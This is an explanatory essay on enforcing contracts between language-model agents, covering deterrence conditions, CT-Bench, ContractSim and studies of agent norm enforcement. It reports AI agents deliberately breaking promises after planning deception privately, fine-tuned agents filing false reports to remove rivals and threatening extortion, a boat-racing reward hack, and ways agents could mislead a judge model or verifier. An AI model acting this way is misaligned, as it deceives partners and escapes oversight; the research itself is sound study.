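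More frequent audits also give the model accurate scores more often, which could improve its answers without any deterrence. The researchers tested this with fine-free audits at p = 0.05, which raised the share only to 0.680, but they did not report the same test at p = 0.2, where the model sees the accurate score four times as often. Similarly, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites evidence from deterrence research on people that the certainty of getting caught matters more than the severity of the sanction.

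A deployed language model is closer to a planner, because it can read the terms before it acts. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant for a simulated company. A state regulation called for suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400.

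The prompt either mentioned no fine or described enforcement in one of three ways. A $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit cannot satisfy qF > g, because q would have to exceed 1. A $4,800 fine with a "possible" audit satisfies it only if q is above 1/2, and a $7,200 fine with a "likely" audit only if q is above 1/3.

When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement, Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it in every trial when no fine was mentioned, in 34% of trials with the small fine, and in every trial with the large one. The drop and recovery fit the condition, but full compliance without a fine does not. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop to a study of daycare centers where parents picked up their children late more often after a fine was introduced, apparently because they treated it as a price. Not all models seem to calculate this way, since five of the twelve never broke the rule under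 the small fine. Each percentage rests on at most 25 trials, and the company, not the model, would have paid the fine.

A single sentence can also change a model's estimate of q. When the prompt stated the rule as a neutral fact, with the small fine in place, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. Adding that another company had been fined raised compliance to 92%. Anyone who can write to such an agent can therefore raise or lower its estimate of how likely enforcement is.

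If a planner can predict when it will be caught, the average value of q is misleading. Suppose an enforcer observes 80% of dealings. An agent that cannot tell which ones faces an expected fine of 1.2 for defecting and always cooperates, but an agent that can tell will defect in the other 20% and never be fined. Wang and colleagues found a faint sign of similar behavior in training. When audits applied only above a fixed threshold, a small excess of answers fell just below it, though the difference from random audits was not statistically clear.

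### Who pays to punish?

So far the fine has cost nothing to impose. Suppose instead that the cheater pays the victim the 1.5 only if the victim pays c to file a claim. Filing gains the victim 1.5 − c, so it files only if c is below 1.5.

If c is 0.5, a lone cooperator files, because filing leaves it with −3 + 1.5 − 0.5 = −2 instead of −3. A would-be defector foresees that it would end with −1.5 instead of the −1 it gets by cooperating, so it cooperates and no one files. If c is 2, filing would leave the lone cooperator with −3.5, so it doesn't file and the defector keeps its gain. The threat to file is not credible in this case, and subgame-perfect equilibrium rules it out.

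When a claim succeeds only with probability q, the victim files if the expected payment qF exceeds the filing cost c, and the contract deters the defector if qF also exceeds the gain from defecting, g. With F = 1.5 and q = 0.8, the expected payment is 1.2, so a filing cost of 1.3 stops the victim from filing and makes the contract worthless. Raising F helps with both conditions as long as the victim receives the money and the defector can pay it. In the Gifting experiment, the fine goes to nobody, so a selfish partner who had been cheated would never trigger it if doing so cost anything.

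With more agents, each would prefer the others to pay for enforcement. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) builds this second-order dilemma into a game where language-model agents contribute to a common pool. Each round, agents choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that does not. Every unit of punishment costs the punisher one token.

Few experiments since 2025 vary the strength or cost of enforcement among AI agents, and most of those that do concern shared funds or social norms. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), language-model agents play the Diner's Dilemma, where people who split a restaurant bill each gain by ordering the expensive dish, and then copy strategies from one another. When the researchers did not specify the size of the punishment or its cost, defectors took over by the second iteration. When punishment cost the offender 6 and the punisher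 1, a strategy of punishing took over. The researchers assigned the strategies and the models followed them exactly, so the result is better evidence of the effect of these two numbers than of whether language models would choose to punish.

Punishment worked less well when the models themselves decided whether to punish. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeats an experiment in which the option to punish had raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens. With language-model agents, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The agents punished generous contributors more than others, and being punished in one round barely affected whom they punished in the next. Renaming the "punishment" a "fee" or "deduction" did not remove the effect, so the study attributes it to the sanction's cost.

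Models also respond differently to that cost. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) let models pay to punish someone who had divided money unfairly between other people. Human participants punish less as punishment becomes more expensive, and OpenAI's GPT models came closest to this pattern. DeepSeek-v3 punished unfair divisions at a high rate almost regardless of the price, while Qwen-2.5 rarely punished at all. An agent that punishes regardless of the price makes a more credible threat than a selfish one, but only if its partner knows it behaves this way and trusts its owner not to change it.

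A direct test of the condition would vary q from below g/F to above it under a contract that agents have signed. None of these experiments does this, and nobody else seems to have done it.

### Agents that report each other

A platform can avoid having to watch every agent by asking agents to report violations. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied how language-model agents use this power in three simulated settings: marketers competing for attention on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing companies sharing a lake. Ye and Steinhardt adapted the rules from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards, and put them in the agents' prompts, so the agents never agreed to them. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

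Half of the agents in each simulation were "bad". The researchers fine-tuned some of these on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which related to the three settings. They prompted others to win at any cost, and some versions of the prompt also hinted at misusing reports or told the agents to do so.

In the simplest mechanism, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported. The fine-tuned agents broke the rules more often than the good ones, and in the social media and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports without having been trained to. One wrote that it was a good idea to report sellers of similar products "to eliminate competition". The platform removed good agents almost as quickly as bad ones. In the lake setting, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing harms every agent, including the one that reports it.

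In the earlier example, the victim could not afford to file a claim. These agents had the opposite problem, because filing was free and a successful report removed a rival. Ye and Steinhardt tried four other mechanisms. They scored each one by comparing how many violators and how many compliant agents it removed over time, where a score of 1 means it did no better than random removal. The table gives the scores against the fine-tuned agents.

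| Mechanism | What the platform does | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | Has a small language model check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | Also removes a reporter whose report fails the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | Weighs reports by the reporter's record before checking | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
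| EscRepVote | Also makes each further false report cost the reporter more | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Backfire was the best mechanism against agents with explicit instructions to misuse reports, scoring 6.83 in the chatbot setting. Against the fine-tuned chatbots, it did worse than random removal because it punished good agents for honest mistakes as severely as bad agents for systematic lying.

RepVote gives each agent a reliability of (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), where v counts its valid reports and f its false ones. A new agent starts at 2/3, and one false report reduces this to 1/2. An agent can exploit the formula by filing enough valid reports to offset its false ones. EscRepVote replaces f with 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f), so one false report reduces a new agent's reliability to 1/3 and a second reduces it to 1/6. By Ye and Steinhardt's analysis, an agent filing 300 reports could keep roughly its starting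 reliability with about 100 false ones under RepVote, but only about 10 under EscRepVote.

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. In 8 of them, it also cost less to run than checking every report, because the platform can ignore reporters with poor records. Making its penalties harsher did not reliably help. When Ye and Steinhardt varied the penalty multiplier, the original value of 3 did best in six of nine cases, and 5 or 7 did best in the other three. Each case had only four runs, and scores went up and down as the multiplier rose, so the experiment provides little evidence about the ideal severity.

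Ye and Steinhardt conclude that enforcement mechanisms have to "anticipate becoming part of the system they govern". Agents will use any procedure that sets q and F for their own ends, so the deterrence condition cannot treat these values as fixed. Some of the fine-tuned agents turned enforcement into a means of extortion by threatening to report competitors.

The scores measure how well a mechanism separates violators from other agents, but not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better. That threat also weakens as the game goes on, because a removed agent loses only its future rewards. A violation in round 15 therefore carries no penalty, and an agent with poor prospects has little to lose even at the start.

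The platform remains a trusted external enforcer, since no agent can evade removal or return under another name. Its judgments depend on a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, far smaller than the 80-billion-parameter agents it checks. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that attack this verifier directly. An agent that fooled it could escape punishment for its own violations and get rivals removed through false reports.

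## Contracts that language-model agents negotiate and a judge model applies

The verifier in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations only had to decide whether an agent had broken a rule the platform wrote. Contracts that agents draft in ordinary language also need interpreting, and some experiments give this job to a judge model, a language model that reads the agreement but has no stake in the game.

In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (2023), Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues tried an early version of such contracts in Minecraft. Each agent used a language model to choose its actions and revised its behavior after feedback from itself and a judge. In one scenario, two agents named Gizmo and Glitch negotiated over a mound of ore. Gizmo could earn 48 emeralds by mining all the iron and Glitch could earn 30 by mining all the diamonds, so an even split required Gizmo to pay Glitch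 9. Glitch asked for 14 and claimed that this would make them equal, but it would have left Gizmo with 34 and Glitch with 44. They settled on 11 after Glitch argued that diamonds take more effort to mine.

Unlike the hand-crafted contracts in the earlier experiments, these let agents choose who did which work as well as the price. In a Minecraft version of Cleanup, agents did better with a contract than without one, and best when the contract gave each of them one permanent job instead of making them switch jobs. Payment was still automatic, as in the earlier experiments. Yocum (2024), in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, an MIT thesis on the same work, calls the experiments preliminary.

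### Promises on a colored board

CT-Bench, a benchmark by Wyse and colleagues, puts language models in a game where they can break their promises. It adapts Colored Trails, which researchers have used since 2004 to study bargaining. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top-left corner of a 4 × 4 board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. The start and the goal are green, and of the other 14 tiles, seven are red and seven are blue. To move onto a tile, a player must give up one chip of its color. Red starts with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue with 14 blue and 2 green, so neither starts with chips of the other's color.

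A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who does not reach it gets 0. If both take the shortest route of six moves, they have 20 chips left between them and score 140 points in total, the most the pair can earn. The normalized joint reward is the pair's total divided by 140.

The 80 boards differ in who needs help:

- On 20 independent boards, each player can reach the goal with its own chips.
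- On 20 mutually dependent boards, neither can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 asymmetric boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs at least one red chip.

In the main version of the game, players promise to "pay for partner", which means covering some of their partner's later moves, instead of swapping chips. When a player tries to step on a tile its partner promised to cover, the partner can still refuse to pay.

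Suppose Red and Blue are on a mutually dependent board and each promises to pay for two of the other's moves, with Blue paying first for Red's two blue tiles. If both keep their promises, each finishes with 10 chips and 70 points. But once Blue has paid, Red can refuse to pay for Blue's red tiles. Red then finishes with 12 chips and 80 points, while Blue is stuck and gets 0. A selfish Blue that foresees this will not pay first, and if neither pays, both get 0.

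The prompt described each model as a selfish agent that should cooperate only if it strictly benefited. It also listed both players' best routes, so the game would test bargaining more than path-finding. Without contracts, the models broke 32% of their promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, broke 1%, and Qwen-3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, broke 94%.

Other experiments have found promise-breaking at least as common. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models broke public, non-binding promises in 56.6% of scenarios in one-shot games. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write a private plan, make a public announcement, and then act. In the conditions with the most deception, models had already planned more than 90% of the broken announcements in private. Some models treated announcements as binding and others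 treated them as cheap talk. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another. A model's record in one game, or with one partner, is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

### Three contracts

In the contract versions of CT-Bench, the players negotiate for up to eight turns before the first move. Qwen-3-235B, a larger Alibaba model, acts as judge, but its role depends on the type of contract.

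| Contract | Record of the terms | Who applies them | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded trading | The judge summarizes the deal as a list of tiles, and both players approve it | Code matches each move to the list | Code moves the promised chip |
| Natural-language trading | The full text of the negotiation | The judge rereads it at every move | Code moves the chip if the judge finds the move covered |
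| Points | The judge summarizes the deal, and both players approve it | Code checks who reached the goal | Code moves up to 20 points from one player's score to the other's |

The two trading contracts are binding contracts, because the chip moves as soon as the players agree, so the giver has no chance to refuse. The points contract is a formal contract, which changes what each player gains if the other finishes but leaves both free to break their promises about tiles.

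Under a coded trading contract, a giver that has run out of the promised chip immediately scores 0. This penalty is severe for a player on its way to the goal, which would lose 20 points and the value of all its remaining chips for failing to deliver a chip worth 5. It has no effect on a player that can no longer finish, because that player is judgment-proof and will score 0 anyway. The points contract avoids this problem by capping the transfer at the 20 points a player earns for finishing, so every player who owes points has enough to transfer.

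### What the contracts changed

Each of six models played against a copy of itself on all 80 boards. The table gives the share of promises each model broke when it had no contract, then the normalized joint reward for each type of contract.

| Model | Promises broken | No contract | Coded trading | Natural language | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
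| Llama Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Reported mean | 32% | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Coded trading contracts raised the mean from 0.77 to 0.89. Almost all of this gain came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had done worst without a contract. Llama Maverick had little room to improve because it already reached 0.97 when nothing enforced its promises. Wyse and colleagues found that both Llama models were much more likely than the others to make trades that brought them no benefit, despite the selfish prompt. Part of their cooperation therefore came from failing to follow instructions, and it might disappear in a model that follows them better.

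The models played each board once per contract type, except GPT-4.1, which played each board five times. The ranking of the contract types stayed the same across the repeated runs, but the share of GPT-4.1's natural-language games in which both players finished changed by ten percentage points.

On mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract and in 79% with a coded one. On asymmetric boards, Blue, the weaker player, scored 68% more with a coded contract than without one, while Red's score did not change significantly. Red opened every negotiation and could finish without Blue, but it rarely gained points from these advantages. In the theory of formal contracts, by contrast, the proposer takes the whole surplus.

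One reason may be that Red gains from a trading contract only if it changes its route to go through blue tiles that Blue has agreed to cover, which saves Red's chips. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to plan the contract and the route together, and settled for balanced deals. In 49% of coded contracts on asymmetric boards, each player covered the same number of tiles. Both players earned more than they could have alone on only 6% of these boards, though no model achieved this on any of them without a contract.

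A points contract lets Red ask for points in exchange for its help. On one board where Blue needed a single red chip, GPT-4.1, playing Red, first asked for 20 points and got 18. If both then took six-move routes, Red would end with 83 points instead of the 70 it could earn alone, and Blue with 57 instead of 0.

But points contracts barely raised the mean joint reward, and the models still broke 30% of their promises to pay for tiles. With 18 points at stake, a selfish Red should give up 5 points to keep a promise. Some players on mutually dependent boards control the tiles next to the goal, so they can get everything they need and then block their partner. These players broke 30% of their promises at those tiles without a contract and 21% with a points contract. The incentive changed the models' behavior in the direction the theory predicts, but by much less.

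On asymmetric boards, Red also negotiated a larger net gain when GPT-4.1 could see the other player's position, chips and best route. The gain was 12.9 points with this information and 5.1 points without it.

### Where the enforcer made the difference

Wyse and colleagues also ran a version of the game that carries out both halves of a chip trade at once, so no promise has to last until a later turn. The mean joint reward was 0.81 without a contract and 0.84 with a coded one. The gain from coded contracts fell from 0.12 to 0.03, which suggests that most of their value came from securing trades in which one player hands over chips before the other. On mutually dependent boards, instant swaps without any contract reached 0.93.

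Enforcement also mattered more with some partners than with others. In another 320 games on mutually dependent boards, GPT-4.1 played against Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-3-30B. The table gives the average scores, with the first mover listed first.

| Pairing | No contract | Coded trading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 and 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0 and 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 |
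| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 |

Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, which kept about three-quarters of its own. For this pair, the contract lowered the total score by 10 to 14 points. Qwen-3-30B, moving first, kept 6 of its 102 promises. It used GPT-4.1's chips to finish and then stopped paying, which left GPT-4.1 with an average of 3.2 points. The coded contract raised GPT-4.1's average to 48.5.

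A points contract did not help GPT-4.1 against Qwen-3-30B. GPT-4.1 scored 0.1 when it moved first and 3.9 when it moved second, about the same as with no contract. Against a partner that ignored the incentive to keep its promises, only a contract that transferred the chips automatically helped.

Contracts raise scores more in games with simpler moves. In *CoopEval*'s four social dilemmas, language models averaged 0.801 with contracts and 0.072 with no mechanism, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*.

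### Why natural language did worse

On mutually dependent boards, both players finished in only 46% of games with a natural-language contract, compared with 61% with no contract. The natural-language contracts were about as good as the coded ones. Under both types, the players together agreed to cover about 2.6 tiles per game. They needed four, two for each player, so they still had to make further promises during play.

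With a coded contract, the players proposed 3.0 such promises per game and accepted 1.4. With a natural-language contract, they proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. If each accepted promise covered one move, the contract and later promises together supplied the four tiles when the contract was coded, but only 3.3 when it was in natural language. If a pair is one chip short, a player can score 0, so a small shortfall can have a large effect.

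Wyse and colleagues examined the reasoning the models wrote when declining to trade. The models cited their existing contract in 94% of these cases under natural-language contracts and 74% under coded ones. The researchers conclude that natural-language contracts made the models too confident that they already had what they needed.

Some of the gap may also come from how the two types of contract take effect. Both players must approve a list of the covered tiles before a coded contract takes effect, so they have a chance to notice a missing tile. A natural-language contract takes effect as soon as the players agree in conversation, and their conversations contain mistakes. In one negotiation on a mutually dependent board, Red offered a red chip for a blue tile. Blue corrected this but then claimed that it could reach the goal without Red, which is impossible on such a board. Red accepted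 the claim and offered better terms. The experiment does not separate the effect of the approval step from that of the wording.

Natural-language contracts lowered joint reward by 0.12 for Haiku and 0.20 for Llama Maverick, both of which had kept most of their promises without contracts. They raised it by 0.15 for Qwen-3-235B and 0.08 for Qwen-3-30B. A contract that a judge applies can help agents that would otherwise cheat each other, even if it makes them careless about the rest of the deal.

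### An easy case for a judge

Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that the judge had approved under natural-language contracts and found three errors, or 0.26%. In each case, the judge had confused a tile with a nearby one in the contract. In one game, it let Blue move to a tile in the first column at Red's expense, though the contract covered only the second and third tiles of that row.

This count includes only moves that the judge approved, so it would miss any enforcement failure in which the judge wrongly refused to apply the contract and the promised chip stayed with the giver. The audit therefore shows that the judge rarely took chips it should not have taken, but not how often it failed to collect chips that a player owed. For coded contracts, the enforcement probability q is 1 as long as the giver has the chip.

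The questions were also easy. The judge had to decide whether the tile an agent moved to matched one mentioned in a short conversation, and it could see both the move and the conversation in full. A contract for a month of software work might require "reasonable effort" or "good documentation", and two honest readers could disagree about whether an agent had met either standard. Language models have done well on some harder cases. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) reports that models with access to public information closely matched the final outcomes of real disputes on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events.

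Players in CT-Bench could influence the judge only through the text of their negotiation, which was all it had to interpret. They could not bribe the judge, replace it or take back a chip it had moved. A more capable player could still exploit the judge by choosing words that its partner would read one way and the judge another, or by adding text meant to steer the judge. It might also learn that the judge confuses neighboring tiles and draft terms that make this mistake likely. The audit measured errors in games where the players' instructions gave them no reason to try any of this.

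Coded contracts reduce this risk because the judge acts only once, before play, and its summary takes effect only after both players approve it. A player who misled the judge would still need its partner to approve the false term. But code can enforce only terms it can represent and check. It could move chips in CT-Bench because the game held both players' inventories.

The experiments also left the judge's neutrality largely untested. Qwen-3-235B judged games between two copies of itself, where a bias toward its own model would not favor either player. It did not play in the games between different models, so those games cannot show whether a judge favors a copy of itself over a rival company's model.

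Wyse and colleagues leave variations in enforcement to future work, along with different penalties for defection, costs of forming a contract and opportunities to renegotiate. They compare ways of writing down a commitment under a reliable enforcer, so their results cannot show how biased, slow or gullible a judge would have to be to become worse than no judge.

### Newer models with no one to enforce the contract

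*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) tests stronger models without an enforcer. In its benchmark, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer negotiate a supply contract in English and then carry it out over 11 weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternating weeks. A language model translates each contract into a formal version, which the researchers use only to score the players' conduct. The customer can withhold payment, and the caterer can keep the money and deliver nothing.

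To test whether models keep contracts, apart from how they negotiate them, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol 180 ready-made contracts. Each model's partner was a program that kept the contract until the model broke it. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often as the customer, typically by withholding the final payment after all the food had arrived. By then it had nothing more to gain from its partner, like Red after Blue has paid for its tiles.

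These rates count a game as a breach if the model violated any term, however small. GPT-5.6 Sol still complied on 83% of the turns it took as the customer before its partner had breached. The program that always tried to comply failed to do so in 2.8% of its games as the caterer because of bad luck with supplies. But difficulty does not explain the models' breaches, since they broke contracts at similar rates when the chance that a compliant player could fulfill the terms rose from 55% to 95%. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, a language model classified 93.6% of customers' breaches and 55.6% of caterers' breaches as deliberate.

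The two sets of rates show that models released in 2026 will break a contract they could easily keep when told simply to maximize their own utility. We can't compare the rates to tell whether stronger models break more promises, because the game and the instructions differ from those in CT-Bench.

Sajja and colleagues then changed the prompts, forbidding the models to break a contract first, telling them that they would deal with the same partner again, or both. Breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games, but the models also earned less, and caterers given both instructions earned much less than the program that always tried to comply. An owner who wants the most profit from an agent therefore has a reason to omit these instructions, and a partner who sees only the signed contract cannot tell whether the agent received them.

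## Conduct that a partner can see but a judge cannot verify

Delegated work is harder to judge than moves in CT-Bench, because the judge usually knows less than the parties do. Suppose a company hires an AI agent to add a feature to its billing program. Anyone can confirm that the agent delivered code that runs. The company's engineers may notice within an hour that the code is muddled and will be expensive to change. A judge who has never worked on the program can't easily tell muddled code from unfamiliar code, and the company and the agent will give opposite accounts of it.

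The company can observe the quality of this code, but a third party cannot verify it. Even the company cannot observe some conduct. For example, if the agent reports that it found no rare errors, the company may not know whether it looked for any.

### Effort that the other party cannot see

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied a principal who sees the result of an agent's work but not the effort behind it. Chance also affects the result, and the agent dislikes risk. If the principal could see the effort, it could pay a fixed fee and penalize the agent for doing too little, which Holmström calls a forcing contract. The 1.5 fine in the prisoner's dilemma works the same way. A principal who sees only the result has to base the agent's pay on it, so the agent's income depends partly on luck.

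In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. If the owner can see the effort, the best contract pays a fixed 0.25 and the repairman's effort is 1. If the owner sees only the running time x, the best payment is (0.25 + 0.5x)², and the effort falls to 0.5. Both contracts maximize the owner's gain plus half the repairman's utility, and this total falls from 0.75 to 0.56.

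Holmström also showed that any additional information about the agent's action, even if imperfect, can make both parties better off. An occasional inspection would therefore help both the owner and the repairman. But it can affect the repairman's pay only if the contract's enforcer can confirm the result.

### Why contracts stay incomplete

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) assume that two managers each invest effort in a joint project, and that each sees what the other has done but a court cannot verify it. Later production decisions are too complex to describe in advance, although the managers can bargain over them later. The first contract can therefore settle only who owns which assets, and the owner of an asset decides any use of it that the contract leaves out. If a publisher's contract with a printer doesn't mention a second print run, for example,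 the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

The same gap can discourage useful work on software. Suppose the agent could spend 1 learning how the company's billing program works, which would make a later job worth 1.5 more. The company would see that the agent had done this, but a court couldn't enforce a promise to reward it because neither side could prove it had happened. If the two split the extra 1.5 evenly when the later job arrives, the agent gets 0.75 and ends up 0.25 worse off. An agent that foresees this doesn't learn the program, and the pair miss out on a gain of 0.5. If the agent owned the code, it could demand a larger share by threatening to withhold the code, but the company would then have less reason to invest in its own side of the project.

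In Oliver Hart and John Moore's 1988 model, the parties can name in advance the goods they may trade, but a court cannot verify what the goods are worth to the buyer or cost the seller.

A complete contract would specify what happens in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists reasons why people rarely write one. They may fail to think of a situation, or decide that covering it would cost too much. They may leave out terms that would be expensive to prove or that a court might misjudge. Sometimes they plan to renegotiate when they know more, or expect a court to fill the gap. A party may also keep quiet about a risk because mentioning it would reveal something that weakens its position.

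A contract can look complete and still fail to express what the parties meant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Among people, law and shared custom supply these missing terms. A judge model that applies a contract between AI agents would have to supply them too.

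Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write mainly about the relationship between an AI system and its designer. They compare a reward function to a contract, since both specify what an agent receives for its conduct, and argue that both inevitably have gaps. For example, OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle around the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. A goal that designers don't know how to turn into a reward corresponds to conduct that a court can't verify.

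An agent that signs contracts for its owner therefore acts under two incomplete agreements, one with its owner and one with its partner. The billing agent might deliver muddled code because its contract with the company did not rule that out, or because its owner trained it to finish jobs quickly.

### Getting the parties to reveal the truth

Economists disagree about how much unverifiable conduct limits contracts. Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that the parties can often get around the problem by agreeing on payoffs in advance and describing the details afterward. A court need not know the truth if the parties play a further game in which lying would leave them worse off.

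A simplified version of one step in their mechanism works as follows. Suppose the company agrees to pay half of what the new feature is worth to it. The feature is worth 10, so the price should be 5, but the company claims it is worth 4 and offers to pay 2. The agent can challenge this claim, with these consequences:

1. The company pays the agent a penalty of 20.
2. The company chooses between keeping the feature at no further charge and giving it up for a payment of 5, which is 1 more than its claimed value.
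3. If the company keeps the feature, the challenge succeeds. If it takes the 5, the challenge fails and the agent pays 40 to a third party.

A company that values the feature at 10 keeps it, which reveals that it lied. It ends with 10 − 20 = −10, compared with 5 if it had told the truth. If the feature really were worth 4, the company would take the 5, and the agent would lose 20 overall by challenging. The agent therefore challenges only false claims, and a company that expects this reports the true value. The court needs to know only what the company claimed, whether it kept the feature, and who owes what, so it never has to judge the code.

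Maskin and Tirole's argument assumes that both parties learn the true state of affairs, can estimate their possible payoffs in advance, and reason backward through the game. It also assumes that a court can check whether a proposed action is possible and can collect the penalties, which have no upper limit in their opening example. Their general theorem allows limited payments but still needs an outcome that leaves both parties worse off and that the court can impose after a failed challenge.

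The company and the agent also have a reason to undo this punishment, because after a failed challenge both would do better by splitting the 40 than by handing it to a third party. Maskin and Tirole therefore assume either that the parties can commit not to renegotiate or that they are at least slightly averse to risk.

Some evidence about effort also falls outside the theorem. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker who produces a blue widget by working and a red one by shirking. The parties can make pay depend on the color if they foresee it. If they don't, asking them about it afterward won't work, because the color affects neither party's payoff and so neither has a reason to report it truthfully. An AI agent's activity log may be similar. It could show whether the agent ran the checks it promised, but it wouldn't affect the code's value, so the contract would have to mention the log from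 the start.

Hart and Moore responded in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give the idea that contracts are incomplete a rigorous basis. Maskin and Tirole list their model among the special cases in which having no contract may be best.

Laboratory evidence is another reason for caution. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) tested a mechanism of the type Maskin and Tirole's proof relies on. Even when buyers and sellers both knew a good's exact value, the mechanism failed to produce truthful reports in a substantial number of cases. Many buyers believed that lying would earn them more. Lying was more frequent and more persistent when participants were slightly uncertain about the value.

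The example above shows how doubts about the other party can break the mechanism. A company that has lied could take the 5 out of spite, losing 5 itself but making the agent lose 20. If the agent thinks this is likely, it won't challenge the lie, and a company that knows this can lie safely. More capable AI agents might reason through the game more reliably than people do, but the agent may still be unsure what the feature is worth to the company. The two parties would also still need a court that can take large sums from either of them.

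### A judge that punishes the innocent

Suppose instead that a judge looks at the work and decides whether the agent broke the contract. Until now, the enforcement probability q has measured only how often the judge penalizes a breach. A judge who cannot fully verify conduct will also sometimes penalize an agent that kept the contract. Let e be the probability of this error. An agent that defects gains g and pays qF on average, while an agent that cooperates pays eF. Cooperation pays when −eF > g − qF, or

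(q − e)F > g.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the 1.5 fine, g is 1, so q − e must exceed 2/3. Suppose the judge is equally accurate whether or not an agent defected. If the judge is right 90% of the time, q = 0.9 and e = 0.1, so defecting raises the expected fine by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. This is more than the gain of 1, so the agents cooperate. At 80% accuracy, q = 0.8 and e = 0.2, so the expected fine rises by only 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and they defect. In general, a judge with accuracy a has q − e = 2a − 1, so cooperation requires a to exceed 5/6, or about 83%.

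If the judge never punished the innocent, catching 80% of breaches would be enough. Wrongful fines weaken deterrence because they reduce the reward for behaving well. Raising the rate of wrongful fines, e, by one percentage point weakens deterrence as much as lowering the rate of caught breaches, q, by one point. A judge who fines everybody catches every breach (q = 1) but deters none, because cooperating no longer avoids the fine.

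Larger fines can compensate for errors as long as q is greater than e, which fits Holmström's finding that even imperfect information is useful. The table shows the fine needed to remove a gain of 1, and the average amount an agent that keeps the contract would pay at that level.

| Judge is right | q − e | Fine must exceed | Average cost to a compliant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.13 |
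| 80% | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 0 | No fine is enough | — |

In the prisoner's dilemma, wrongful fines cancel out on average, because each agent pays them as often as it receives them. In the billing contract, only the agent risks a fine, so it will ask for a higher price to cover its expected losses. If careful work costs the agent 1 and is worth 3 to the company, the contract creates a gain of 2. With a judge who is right 60% of the time and fines that go to a third party, wrongful fines would use up the whole gain. Paying the fines to the company avoids this loss but gives the company a reason to complain about good work.

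Another option is to use several judges. If three judges each have an 80% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time. That is enough for the 1.5 fine to deter defection. But three copies of the same judge model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so adding copies might barely improve accuracy.

### Paying for a passed test

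The company could avoid judging the code by paying a bonus F if the code passes a set of automatic tests. The same condition applies, with q as the chance that careless work fails the tests and e as the chance that careful work does. A test result is easy to verify, but the parties still need it to depend on the quality of the work, which is what they care about.

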